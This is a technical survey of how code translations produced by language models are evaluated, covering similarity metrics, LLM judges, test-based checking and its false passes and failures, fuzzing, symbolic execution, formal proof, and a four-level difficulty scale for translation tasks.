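Evtikhiev and colleagues compared the scores from BLEU and five other metrics with programmers' judgments of short Python programs. To decide whether a difference between two models was statistically significant, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the test set and checked how consistently one model scored higher. ROUGE-L, in the table below, uses the longest sequence of tokens that two programs share in the same order, and ChrF counts matching runs of one to six characters.

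| Metric | Conflicts, gap of 2–5 points | Conflicts, gap of 5–10 points | Conflicts, gap over 10 points | Conflicts, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.7% |
| METEOR | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 14.2% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 16.5% |
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 18.0% |
| RUBY | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% | 19.2% |

Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that a gap of less than five points isn't enough to name the better model with 95% certainty. In the table, however, BLEU, METEOR and CodeBLEU miss the 95% mark even with gaps of 5 to 10 points. The two metrics made for code are also among the three worst overall. One-line programs give them little structure to work with, but ChrF uses no structure and has the fewest conflicts. It may benefit from giving partial credit for similar names.

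The last column includes pairs of models that the metric did not separate. Programmers found a difference in most of those pairs (81% for CodeBLEU), so a tie on CodeBLEU is poor evidence that two models are equally good.

On a second dataset, Python classes for cards in the video game Hearthstone, Evtikhiev and colleagues put the threshold at two points. BLEU scores still conflicted with the programmers' judgments in 27.3% of pairs with a gap of four points or more. A team working on translation therefore can't simply adopt either threshold.

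### Language models as judges

A language model can read the source program and the translation and give a score, with no reference at all. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, tested this on 150 translations between Java, Python, C and C++. Two people scored each translation from 1 to 5, considering both its consistency with the source and its readability. Their scores had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. The automatic scores had these correlations with the two people's average:

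| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring ten translations at a time over five rounds (BatchEval) | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, one translation at a time | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a much smaller model | 0.46 |
| ChrF++, a variant of ChrF | 0.34 |
| BERTScore, an embedding score, with a code model | 0.32 |
| BLEU | 0.28 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.25 |

Large models judge translations far better than the metrics do, though the dataset probably exaggerates their lead. Its references come from Rosetta Code, a wiki of solutions to programming tasks, and can differ noticeably from the source program, even in what they do. This puts any metric that compares the output with a reference at a disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues tested code written from descriptions instead, the best judge scored 0.69, close to METEOR's 0.66.

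The human scores also don't measure correctness. In one example, a C program prints five numbers using its own random number generator with a fixed seed. The Python translation calls the standard library's generator without setting the seed, so it prints different numbers each time. The two human raters gave the translation an average of 3.25 and GPT-4o gave it 3, but it would fail a test that compared the outputs. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the replaced generator but left out that the new range goes up to 1,000,000, while the original stops at 999,999, which is the same kind of mistake as writing `<=` for `<`.

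Judges do worse at choosing the better of two translations. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time, where guessing among "first", "second" and "draw" would give 33%. Wang and colleagues also report that when they swapped the order of the two translations, its verdict stayed the same for only 13% of pairs. These two figures are incompatible. If the verdicts on a pair conflict, at most one of them is right, so a judge that is consistent on 13.33% of pairs can be right at most 56.67% of the time, which is below the reported 57.33%. BatchEval's reported accuracy of 65.33% also exceeds its maximum, 60.67%. Perhaps they compared the labels "first" and "second" directly, although a consistent judge should switch labels when the order changes. The effect of order is therefore uncertain, but the low accuracy is enough reason to prefer scoring each translation separately.

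In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues asked eight models whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but was still frequently wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, calls LLM judges particularly effective for translation, but cites a single study for this. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes them as promising but fragile, because their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models are probably better judges, but each would need its own check against known errors.

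### When the code cannot be run

Similarity scores and judges are most useful where tests are unavailable. A function may depend on a project that the evaluator doesn't have, or a COBOL program may need a mainframe. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) uses a language model as a judge in this setting, alongside automatic checks of the code. It tests the judge by comparing its scores with human ones, and by creating three progressively worse versions of each translation, which a good judge should score in the right order. Any team can test a judge this way on its own code, and can include one-operator bugs among the worse versions.

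Judges can also help assess properties that ordinary tests don't cover. *When Code Crosses Borders* (2025) studies whether translation introduces security flaws. Its automated judge reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.2%, and human reviewers settled disputed cases in the main study.

Plain similarity scores have the same uses as BLEU, such as comparing versions of one model and giving partial credit. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of removing empty values from a Python dictionary. One attempt is right except for a stray bracket and a condition that is slightly too broad, while another just lists all the values. Both fail every test, but a programmer would much rather start from the first. For giving partial credit, ChrF is better supported by evidence than CodeBLEU and simpler to compute, since it needs no parser. A high score on either metric does not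 guarantee that a translation works.

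## What do tests show, and when do they give the wrong verdict?

Running translated code shows what it does, which a similarity score cannot show. But tests can give the wrong verdict too. A correct translation can fail because the evaluator compiled it with the wrong settings, and a wrong one can pass because no test triggers the mistake.

### From prompt to verdict

CodeTransBenchmark, a framework from Kowalczuk and colleagues, follows the usual steps. They used it to produce and check 67,071 translations by eight open models that can run on local hardware. The framework does the following:

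1. It compiles and runs the source program on its own tests, and discards the program if anything fails. This removed 54 of AVATAR's 499 programs.
2. It puts the source program into a prompt that names both languages, gives an example and asks for the answer in a code block, which starts and ends with three backticks.
3. It extracts the code from the model's answer.
4. It compiles the code, if the target language requires that.
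5. It runs the program on each test input, with a time limit.
6. It compares the output with the expected output.
7. It records a success, or classifies the failure as a compilation error, a runtime error, a timeout or a wrong output.

It is easy to forget to check first that the source program passes its own tests. If it fails them, a faithful translation will fail them too, and the failure will be wrongly counted as the model's error.

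### The first comparison with BLEU

In 2020, Lachaux and colleagues reported computational accuracy next to BLEU and exact match for all six directions between C++, Java and Python. These are TransCoder's results with one translation per function:

| Direction | Exact match (%) | BLEU | CA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 |
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 |
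| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 |

In Lachaux and colleagues' results, BLEU and computational accuracy put the six translation directions in the same order, and the correlation between the two scores is about 0.98. These figures don't support their conclusion that BLEU does not correlate well with computational accuracy. All the translations come from one model, so differences in style between models can't distort the ranking.

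The table shows that BLEU is a poor measure of how many translations work. Translations from C++ to Java have a BLEU score of 85.4, yet 39% of them fail. BLEU is only 5.5 points lower for Python to Java than for C++ to Python, but computational accuracy is 20 points lower.

### Correct translations that fail

Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, looked for false failures in GPT-4o's translations of programs from CodeNet, AVATAR and EvalPlus. About 600 of the 6,164 translations failed at first, and they inspected 150 of those. They blamed the evaluation if they could make a translation pass by correcting the setup alone, without touching the translated code. They found several ways in which working code can fail:

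- The compile command may lack a linker flag. A C program that uses the mathematics library may need `-lm`, which tells the compiler to link that library. Evaluation scripts often run just `gcc file.c -o file`, so the build fails. Programs that use libraries for cryptography or very large numbers have the same problem.
- The time limit may come from the source language. If a benchmark sets the limit for a fast C++ program, a Python translation of the same algorithm can exceed it simply because Python is slower.
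- The test itself may be wrong. EvalPlus has Python tests, and a language model converted them to Java. The conversion introduced errors in about 5–10% of the 164 cases, mostly through mismatched types. Naming the Java types in the conversion prompt reduced this to under 1%.
- The program may never call its main function. The model writes the right logic but leaves out the lines that start it, so the program runs and prints nothing.

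The last of these is arguably a real failure, since a program that prints nothing does not behave like its source. Rabbi and colleagues count it separately from the failures that the setup causes for every model. A simple rule that checks for the missing call can repair it automatically.

Rabbi and colleagues do not report how many of the 150 cases were false failures, though they call the number significant. GPT-4o passed about 90% of the time, so false failures can't have lowered its score by more than about 10 points. Three people each inspected a separate part of the sample, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have disagreed.

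False failures matter more as models improve. Suppose a faulty setup rejects two correct translations in every hundred. That hardly matters for a model that gets half its translations wrong, but it could account for every remaining failure of a very good model.

### Getting the code out of the answer

Models often surround their code with explanations, even when the prompt asks for code only. If the evaluator compiles the whole answer, a sentence such as "Here is the translation" causes a compilation error.

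Kowalczuk and colleagues tried four ways of extracting the code from the same answers. Their most elaborate method, flexible extraction, gives each line a score. Semicolons, brackets and keywords raise the score, while bullet points and phrases that typically open an explanation lower it. The method also repairs missing code-block markers. The table gives computational accuracy for three of the eight models:

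| Extraction method | Codestral | Dolphin-Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the code-block markers | 23.68% | 24.43% | 11.25% |
| Also remove common opening phrases | 53.30% | 26.02% | 17.41% |
| Assume the answer has the requested format | 53.57% | 25.25% | 0.00% |
| Flexible extraction | 56.29% | 27.53% | 17.91% |

Codestral comes slightly behind Dolphin-Mixtral with the simplest clean-up, but produces twice as many working translations with flexible extraction. Llama 3 scores zero when the evaluator assumes that the model follows the requested format, although about 18% of its translations work.

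Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format on the Evaluation*, found an even larger effect with eleven open models and 3,820 translation tasks. Average accuracy was 4.92% when they compiled the answers directly. It rose to 31.92% when they asked for a code block and extracted its contents with a text pattern. WizardCoder Python 34B went from 0% to 43.85%, the best score of the eleven.

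The same change cut the score of another model, Mixtral, from 35.60% to 0%. The text pattern stayed the same, but the new prompt replaced a plainer one and ended by opening a code block for the model to fill. Mixtral opened a second block, so the pattern captured the wrong text. A score of zero is therefore a reason to read some of the answers before concluding that the model can't translate.

Stray text in models' answers is probably a smaller problem than it used to be. When the prompt told the model to return only code, without any description, Rabbi and colleagues found stray text in fewer than 1% of answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder, and in about 5% of answers from Magicoder, a smaller model.

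### Wrong translations that pass

A test can reveal a bug only if its input triggers the bug. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, ten random inputs will all miss it 60% of the time, while a hundred will all miss it 0.6% of the time. More tests don't help if none of their inputs can trigger the bug. The Python averaging function with `//` differs from the C++ original only when the sum is negative and odd, so a million tests with positive numbers would all pass.

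Lachaux and colleagues chose their ten test inputs per function with some care. One function takes a number written as a string and checks whether it is divisible by 13. On strings of random letters it might always return false, and a translation consisting only of `return False` would then pass. So they made some strings from digits only, and checked by hand any function that gave the same output on all ten inputs. But no choice of inputs can make up for missing kinds of programs, and *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) points out that TransCoder's accuracy is unknown for language features that the test set lacks.

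Pan and colleagues report a strong correlation between the number of tests per program and the share of translations that fail, from 0.64 to 0.85 depending on the model. They infer that larger test suites are better at detecting changes in behaviour. This is plausible, but their datasets also differ in difficulty:

| Dataset | Programs | Tests | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 82.0% |
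| AVATAR | 499 | 6,255 | 61.5% |
| EvalPlus | 164 | 2,682 | 79.3% |

GPT-4 does almost as well on EvalPlus, which has about 16 tests per program, as on CodeNet, which has one. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that Codestral's translations failed to compile more often on AVATAR than on CodeNet, and the number of tests can't affect whether a program compiles. Pan and colleagues' correlation therefore can't show how many wrong translations a larger test suite would catch.

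### Re-testing translations that had passed

A better way to measure false passes is to rerun passing translations on new inputs. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, did this for systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Of 34 such systems, eleven had publicly available C and Rust code that could be run and compared.

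All eleven had released wrong translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, and the systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126. Here are three that passed:

- VERT translated a function for the nth hexagonal number, which is n(2n − 1). The Rust version returns n², so for n = 3 it gives 9 instead of 15.
- C2SaferRust translated the Unix tool `tail`. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but the Rust version prints the last three lines.
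- His2Trans translated a function that appends the first n characters of a string to some text. The Rust version ignores n and appends the whole string. His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own on this library, and none of them calls the function. The original project has a test that does, and the Rust version fails it.

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect. For three others, the check used such an input but examined only part of the result. In one of those three, the test program printed a failure message but returned exit code 0, which normally means success, and the check read only the exit code.

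Some of the 160 defects would rarely matter in practice. Hassnain classes 93 as wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, but another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 more, the Rust differs from the C because it corrects a bug or matches an expected result stored with the benchmark. Hassnain's tests also missed some defects. To measure how many, Hassnain planted bugs in code that agreed with the C and ran the tests again. The tests caught between 20% and 91% of the planted bugs, depending on the system.

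### Differential fuzzing

A differential fuzzing tool generates random inputs, runs the source program and the translation on each, and reports any difference it finds within a time limit. The source program supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), a study of a C-to-Rust system, uses this method but treats it as a weak check of equivalence, because the tool may not have tried an input that exposes a difference.

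Fuzzing had mixed results in Hassnain's re-test. The fuzzer in a system called FLOURINE had rejected all six defective files in the system's release, which mistakenly included rejected first attempts in place of the accepted versions. AdaTrans, another system, accepted a program that crashes when n = 1 because none of its fuzzing inputs used that value. According to VERT's records, all 48 of its defective translations passed its fuzzer, but the released command only replays saved inputs, and VERT had released none for these functions.

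Fuzzing can also produce false failures. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. Any result in the translation is then acceptable, so a different output from the C program's doesn't show that the translation is wrong. Hassnain ran VERT's fuzzer for 30 seconds on each of 36 defective functions. The fuzzer reported a failure for 24 of them, but only six of those reports showed a real difference on an input for which C defines the result.

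### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values. For the hexagonal-number function, it would in effect produce the formulas n(2n − 1) and n², and a solver would look for an n that makes them differ, such as 2. One run can cover a huge number of inputs, but every branch and loop adds paths to follow, so tools often set a limit.

VERT used a related method, bounded model checking, and limited n to 0 and 1, the only two values for which the formulas agree. The check would therefore have missed the bug even if it had worked. But it never reached the comparison, because it fixed the Rust function's input at 12 while restricting the C version's input to 0 or 1. Hassnain found that none of VERT's 90 recorded passes on this check had reached the comparison.

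A tool may also leave out part of a program's behaviour to keep the analysis manageable. *RustAssure* (2025) presents a tool that symbolically tests C and Rust functions against each other. According to Hassnain, its check of individual functions replaces some calls with stand-ins. One of the Rust translations released with the paper, a parser for comma-separated files, no longer distinguishes an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks. The parser reports its fields through those calls, so the check couldn't have detected the difference.

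The method works better on small programs with few paths. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) applied it to eBPF programs, which extend the Linux kernel and must finish within a bounded number of steps. They proved 109 of 115 Rust translations equivalent to the C originals, except in executions that trigger certain safety failures. They could prove equivalence for only parts of three others, and the last three were too complex to analyse.

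A difference between the C program and its Rust translation can also reveal a bug in the C. Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs this way, including two that leaked secret kernel addresses, and the developers have fixed eight of the nine. Forcing the Rust to match the C would have reproduced these bugs.

### Formal proof and its cost

A formal proof can cover every input and any number of loop iterations. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) first compile a C program and its Rust translation to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the C and Rust compilers share. AI agents then write a proof that the C program allows everything the Rust program can do. The proof assistant Rocq checks each step, so nobody has to trust the agents.

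Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol translate 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark:

| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 |
| Genuine difference found | 3 |
| False alarm | 23 |
| No result, because of an unsupported feature | 7 |

The three genuine differences are very unlikely to matter in practice. One requires a string of more than four billion characters, and the other two appear only when memory allocation fails. The false alarms come from undefined behaviour again. The C source leaves a result undefined, but the compiled version gives it a definite value, and the proof requires the Rust to match that value.

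Each translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, or about $1,500 for the whole set. That seems cheap for a proof, though the programs average only 13.3 lines and the longest has 154. The proofs also rely on hand-chosen restrictions on the inputs and on the researchers' descriptions of what library functions do. A mistake in either could cause a wrong translation to be accepted.

Hassnain's re-test found errors in 48 of 305 older translations that VERT had released for programs in the same benchmark. The fall from 48 faulty translations to three rare errors suggests that newer models are much better at translating short functions, although the two studies define errors differently and do not cover exactly the same programs. Ordinary test suites may now have few real errors left to find in translations of these programs.

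### Test items seen in training

Solutions on sites such as GeeksforGeeks are public, so a model may have seen the answer during training and reproduce it instead of translating. The reproduced answer passes the tests, but the score is then a less reliable guide to how well the model would translate a company's private code.

Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge this risk for CodeNet and AVATAR. They wrote the 14 tasks in their third dataset, BitHacks, by hand, so models are less likely to have seen the exact programs. Codestral's accuracy on BitHacks was 55%, between its 50% on AVATAR and 61% on CodeNet. However, the BitHacks figure comes from only 56 translations, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The tasks also come from a public collection of C tricks, so the models may know the algorithms even if they haven't seen these versions.

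Repair can cause a similar problem even when nothing has leaked into the training data. Many systems test a translation, show the model what failed and ask for a new version. If the final score uses the same tests, the model may have fitted its code to them. Of the 25 C-to-Rust systems in Hassnain's survey that run inputs during repair, only six report results on inputs not used in repair.

### Speed

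Most test suites ignore speed unless a program exceeds the time limit. *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two models' translations of a greatest common divisor algorithm from C++ to Python. Both versions pass the ordinary tests in about 0.02 seconds. Given two numbers around two billion, one version still takes 0.02 seconds, but the other takes 11.2 seconds because its model moved a step that makes the algorithm fast out of the loop.

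Gong and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 tasks from TransCoder-test, added ten demanding inputs to each, and tested 28 models. Among the correct translations, 23.5% used more than twice as much time or memory as the best translation of the same program. This share would presumably be lower on ordinary benchmarks, because this one includes only tasks where correct translations differed noticeably in efficiency.

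Claude-4-think was the most accurate model, passing the tests on 95.5% of tasks, but its translations scored lower for speed than those of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which passed on 91.6%. On a scale where 0 is the slowest known translation of a program and 100 is the fastest, Claude-4-think averaged 49.6 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B averaged 54.8, even though wrong translations count as 0 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had more of them.

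Gong and colleagues also examined 327 inefficient translations by hand. In about two-thirds of them, the model had replaced something in the source code with a correct but slower equivalent. For example, some translations into C++ replaced Java's `HashMap` with `std::map`, which takes longer to find an item as the collection grows, instead of `std::unordered_map`, which takes roughly constant time, as `HashMap` does. Only 12% had a problem with the algorithm itself, but those took on average 372 times as long as the best translation. A few extreme cases dominate that average, and the median was 3.2 times.

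A time limit alone can't distinguish a poor translation from a slow target language. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each translation with other correct ones in the same language.

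## How can translations be graded from token replacement to algorithm rewriting?

A pass rate gives every program the same weight, whether translating it takes a one-keyword change or a complete redesign. Jiao and colleagues therefore sorted translation tasks into four types of increasing difficulty: token, syntax, library and algorithm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (2025) repeats the scale.

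### The findings behind the scale

Jiao and colleagues first checked which parts of a program models get wrong. They had CodeBERT, CodeT5, TransCoder and TransCoder-ST each translate 100 Java functions from TransCoder-test into C++, then checked the elements of each translation by hand and ran unit tests on the whole function.

| What had to be right | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keywords and identifiers | 98.5% on average |
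| Syntactic structures and symbols | Over 97% for three models, about 90% for CodeBERT |
| Library calls | 86.25% on average |
| Behaviour in the unit tests | 75.25% on average |

They conclude that models are best at tokens, followed by syntax, libraries and algorithms. The figures support this order for the first three, but the pass rate doesn't measure algorithm rewriting. A translation with a wrong keyword or library call will usually fail its tests, so the pass rate would probably be the lowest figure even if no function needed a new algorithm. When Jiao and colleagues later sorted TransCoder-test by type, they found no algorithm-level pairs in it.

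The case for an algorithm level comes from a second experiment, in which a fine-tuned CodeT5 was run on three benchmarks and its outputs were grouped by BLEU score. Outputs scoring above 80 tended to be short functions with basic data types and simple arithmetic. Those below 50 had complex variables and library calls, or a reference that used a different algorithm. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because BLEU also penalises correct translations that differ from the reference.

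### Easy pairs in the older benchmarks

The second experiment also showed how many easy pairs the benchmarks contain. On each of them, between 83% and 89% of CodeT5's outputs scored above 80 BLEU, and at most 4.6% scored below 50. Many outputs matched the reference exactly:

| Benchmark | Direction | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | Java to C# | 681 of 1,000 |
| XLCoST | Java to C++ | 511 of 1,000 |
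| TransCoder-test | Java to C++ | 305 of 948 |

In CodeXGLUE, more than a quarter of the pairs handle web requests in the same way, and only the name of the request type changes. This pattern is just as common in the training data, so a fine-tuned model can learn it and get all of these pairs right. If CodeT5 got them all right, it matched fewer than 58% of the remaining references. Removing exact duplicates would not remove these pairs, because each function has a different request name.

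Repetitive code is normal in real software, so a company porting a library like the ones in CodeXGLUE would also find much of the work easy. But these easy pairs can't show which of two good models is better.

The exact matches also make the other two benchmarks look easier than they are, because CodeT5 had already learned the style of GeeksforGeeks. Jiao and colleagues labeled 384 pairs in TransCoder-test as token-level, 341 as syntax-level and 223 as library-level. Only 41% are token-level, the easiest type, so the benchmark's clearest gap is at the algorithm level.

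### The four types

Jiao and colleagues define each type by the knowledge that a translator needs:

| Type | What differs between source and translation | Keywords | Grammar | Library interfaces | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, token | Single tokens, such as keywords and names | Needed | No | No | No |
| 2, syntax | Structures, such as declarations, loops and type conversions | Optional | Needed | No | No |
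| 3, library | Calls to libraries | Optional | Optional | Needed | No |
| 4, algorithm | The method of solving the problem | Optional | Optional | Optional | Needed |

A translator has to learn a library's interface separately from the language's own keywords and grammar. The interface is the set of functions the library offers, including what they do and what arguments they take.

If a translation needs several kinds of knowledge, the hardest one decides its type. A type 4 pair therefore need not involve any library.

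These are the main changes in Jiao and colleagues' examples of the first three types:

| Type | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `INT_MIN` | `Integer.MIN_VALUE` |
| 2 | `int count[26] = {0};` | `int count[] = new int[26];` |
| 2 | `for(char x : s)` | `for(int i = 0; i < s.length(); i++)` |
| 3 | `st.top()` | `st.peek()` |
| 3 | `str.compare(v[i])==0` | `str.equals(v.get(i))` |

Their type 4 example computes a factorial. The C++ version uses a loop (some names are changed here):

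```cpp
int factorial(int n) {
    int product = 1;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) product *= i;
    return product;
}
```

The Java version calls itself instead:

```java
int factorial(int n) {
    if (n == 0 || n == 1) return 1;
    return n * factorial(n - 1);
}
```

Most real functions mix several kinds of change. This C++ function checks whether any odd number occurs twice in a list:

```cpp
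bool hasRepeatedOdd(vector<int> v) {
    unordered_set<int> seen;
    for (int x : v) {
        if (x % 2) {
            if (seen.count(x)) return true;
            seen.insert(x);
        }
    }
    return false;
}
```

A close Java translation is:

```java
boolean hasRepeatedOdd(List<Integer> v) {
    Set<Integer> seen = new HashSet<>();
    for (int x : v) {
        if (x % 2 != 0) {
            if (seen.contains(x)) return true;
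            seen.add(x);
        }
    }
    return false;
}
```

To classify the pair, go through the differences from easiest to hardest:

1. `bool` becomes `boolean`, which is a token change (type 1).
2. `if (x % 2)` becomes `if (x % 2 != 0)`. C++ treats any non-zero number as true, while Java's grammar requires a true-or-false value (type 2).
3. `unordered_set` becomes `HashSet`, `count` becomes `contains` and `insert` becomes `add`. These changes require knowledge of both libraries (type 3).
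4. Both versions go through the list once and remember the odd numbers seen so far, so the algorithm is the same.

The pair is therefore type 3. It would still be type 3 if the function had 100 more lines that needed no change, or 20 more library calls, because the type depends only on the hardest kind of change, regardless of how many changes there are.

### The comparison with code clones

Jiao and colleagues cite a similar scale for code clones, which are duplicated or similar pieces of code. Roy and colleagues also sorted these into four types, and Roy and Cordy (2018), in *Benchmarks for Software Clone Detection*, give the definitions:

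| Type | Differences allowed between two clones |
|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments |
| 2 | Also names, literal values and data types |
| 3 | Also changed, added or removed statements |
| 4 | Any, as long as both pieces perform the same computation |

The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. Two functions that differ only in variable names are type 2 clones, but a translation that changes only names is type 1. The first three clone types depend on how much of the text has changed, while the translation types depend on what the translator has to know.

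Clone types are also nested, whereas each translation has only one type. *Challenges of the dynamic detection of functionally similar code fragments* (2012) explains that every type 2 clone is also a type 3 clone.

The scales are closest at type 4, where both cover code that does the same job in a different way. But a clone detector compares two pieces of code that already exist, so it makes sense to label the pair. A translator starts with only the source program, so the difficulty of its task can't depend on a translation somebody else wrote.

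### Does the type belong to the program or to the pair?

In the factorial example, the C++ loop is already a valid Java method, so a translator could copy it into a Java class without changing any tokens. The pair is type 4 only because the person who wrote the reference chose recursion. If the reference had used the loop, the same task would be easier than most type 1 tasks.

The two versions behave differently when n is negative. The loop returns 1, while the recursive version keeps calling itself until the program runs out of stack space and crashes.

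In another example, from Jiao and colleagues' conference slides, the translation sums an array with a loop, while the reference uses the C++ library function `accumulate()`. The translation scores only 41.56 BLEU. By the definitions, this pair is at least type 3, although a translator can write the loop without knowing that `accumulate()` exists.

The same thing seems to have happened to a whole benchmark. Jiao and colleagues describe most of HumanEval-X as type 4. They also used the original HumanEval problems in G-TransEval, yet found so little type 4 code that they had to take 25 C# samples from Microsoft's documentation. This is probably because HumanEval-X contains solutions written from scratch in each language, while Jiao and colleagues translated existing solutions and stayed closer to them. If so, the same problems are mostly type 4 in HumanEval-X and mostly types 1 to 3 in G-TransEval.

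One way to repair the definition is to label each task with the lowest type that any correct translation could have. The factorial loop would then be type 1 and `hasRepeatedOdd` would stay type 3, whatever the reference looked like. The label would describe the task rather than the reference translation, though someone would have to look for the closest translation.

The distinction between close translation and rewriting is much older than this scale. Waters drew it in the 1980s in *Program Translation via Abstraction and Reimplementation*. He observed that nearly all translators convert a program piece by piece and then refine the result, which makes them insensitive to the program's global features. He proposed working out what the program computes and then implementing that from scratch. Waters treated these as two methods of translation, and a translator could apply either one to the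 factorial loop.

### When the target language has no counterpart

Sometimes a translator has no choice but to rewrite. Python's `zip` goes through two lists in step:

```python
for a, b in zip(xs, ys):
    total += a * b
```

Java has no built-in equivalent, so the usual translation counts through the positions:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < Math.min(xs.length, ys.length); i++)
    total += xs[i] * ys[i];
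```

Jiao and colleagues use type 4 both for functions like `zip` that have no counterpart in the target language and for freely chosen changes of algorithm. These cases have little in common. Every reference translation must replace `zip`, but the replacement is routine and the algorithm stays the same.

Other missing features take more work to translate. *The Java Language Environment* (Gosling and McGilton, 1996) lists features of C and C++ that Java left out, including `goto` statements, operator overloading and multiple inheritance (building one class from several others). A `goto` that leaves two nested loops is easy to translate, because Java has a `break` that can leave several loops at once. A C++ program that relies on multiple inheritance may need a new class design.

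The label should also depend on the version of the target language, because languages change. The same list included enumerated types, which Java gained in 2004, so a translation that once required a rewrite may now need almost no change.

### Is library knowledge always harder than syntax?

The scale assumes that library changes (type 3) are harder than syntax changes (type 2). The results of the four small models in the first experiment fit this assumption, but Jiao and colleagues saw no clear drop in performance from type 2 to type 3 when they tested two large language models. These models have seen the common libraries many times in training.

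Syntax can also be the harder part of a translation. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that all eight of their models struggled to write Go, which they attribute to its strict syntax and language rules. The weakest models did best on translations into Java and Python and failed on nearly all translations into Go and Rust. Syntax may not be the only cause, since Go and Rust also have different libraries and the models may have seen less code in them.

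Some models still make mistakes below the library level. *TIT* (2025) describes "syntactic confusion", in which a model leaves source-language tokens in its output or continues the source program instead of translating it. StarCoder2-7B, a small open model, made this error when translating a short Python function into Java.

Changing a single token can also require a good deal of knowledge. In the averaging function, the change from `/` to `//` looks like type 1, but the translator has to know that both numbers are integers.

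Library knowledge (type 3) also covers a wide range, from replacing `top()` with `peek()` to replacing a third-party machine-learning package. *TransLibEval* (2025) reports that models passed the tests on more than 78% of tasks in almost every translation direction when the code used no third-party libraries, but did far worse when it used them.

Difficulty also depends on the direction of translation, which the scale doesn't account for. Translating a Java function into Python means deleting its type declarations, while translating it back means working out what the types should be, even though both are syntax changes in the same pair of programs. Fan and colleagues identify type inference as a particular challenge when translating from languages that state little about types to languages that state more. Jiao and colleagues likewise found that Python to Java and JavaScript to Java were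 among the hardest directions for type 2 and 3 translations.

G-TransEval also uses the same 125 type 1 programs for every translation direction, which conflicts with a literal reading of the definitions. A loop that starts `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` can stay the same in Java, but in Python it becomes `for i in range(n):`, which is a change of syntax.

### Would two people choose the same type?

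Jiao and colleagues do not report how often people agreed on the types, and their examples suggest room for disagreement. The type 1 example uses `Integer.MIN_VALUE`, a constant from a Java library class, and the type 2 example calls `charAt()` and `length()`, methods of Java's `String` class. A strict rater could call both examples type 3, while a more relaxed one could treat such basic features as part of the language.

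Later papers don't always report the labels correctly. Macedo and colleagues list the four levels as syntax, library, semantic and algorithm, replacing Jiao and colleagues' token level with a semantic one.

Research on clones gives some idea of how much experts might disagree. In *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment*, Kapser, Anderson and colleagues (2007) asked eight clone researchers to decide whether each of 20 pairs of code fragments from the database system PostgreSQL was a clone. Only half the pairs got the same answer from at least seven of the eight. That is well above the roughly 7% expected from coin tosses, but low for experts answering a yes-or-no question. The discussion afterwards showed that they had noticed the same features but weighed them differently. For example, some counted a common idiom as a reason to call a pair a clone, and others as a reason not to.

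The researchers in that study deliberately worked without a shared definition, so raters with Jiao and colleagues' definitions would probably agree more often. Raters can still disagree when they have a written definition. In *An Assessment of Type-3 Clones as Detected by State-of-the-Art Tools*, Tiarks, Koschke and Falke (2009) say type 3 clones are hard to detect because their definition is vague. For translations, a rule on whether basic string methods count as library calls would remove one obvious source of disagreement. Two raters could then label a sample independently and publish how often they agreed.

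### Grading the source program instead

Another way to grade difficulty is to measure the source program, which requires no reference translation or raters. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) does this for IRIS-14B, a model that translates the internal code compilers work on. The model succeeded more often than not on programs with fewer than 50 lines, 4 loops, 3 levels of nesting and 8 conditionals. It usually failed on larger and more complex programs. Error rates were roughly 20–25% higher for code with pointers and array reads.

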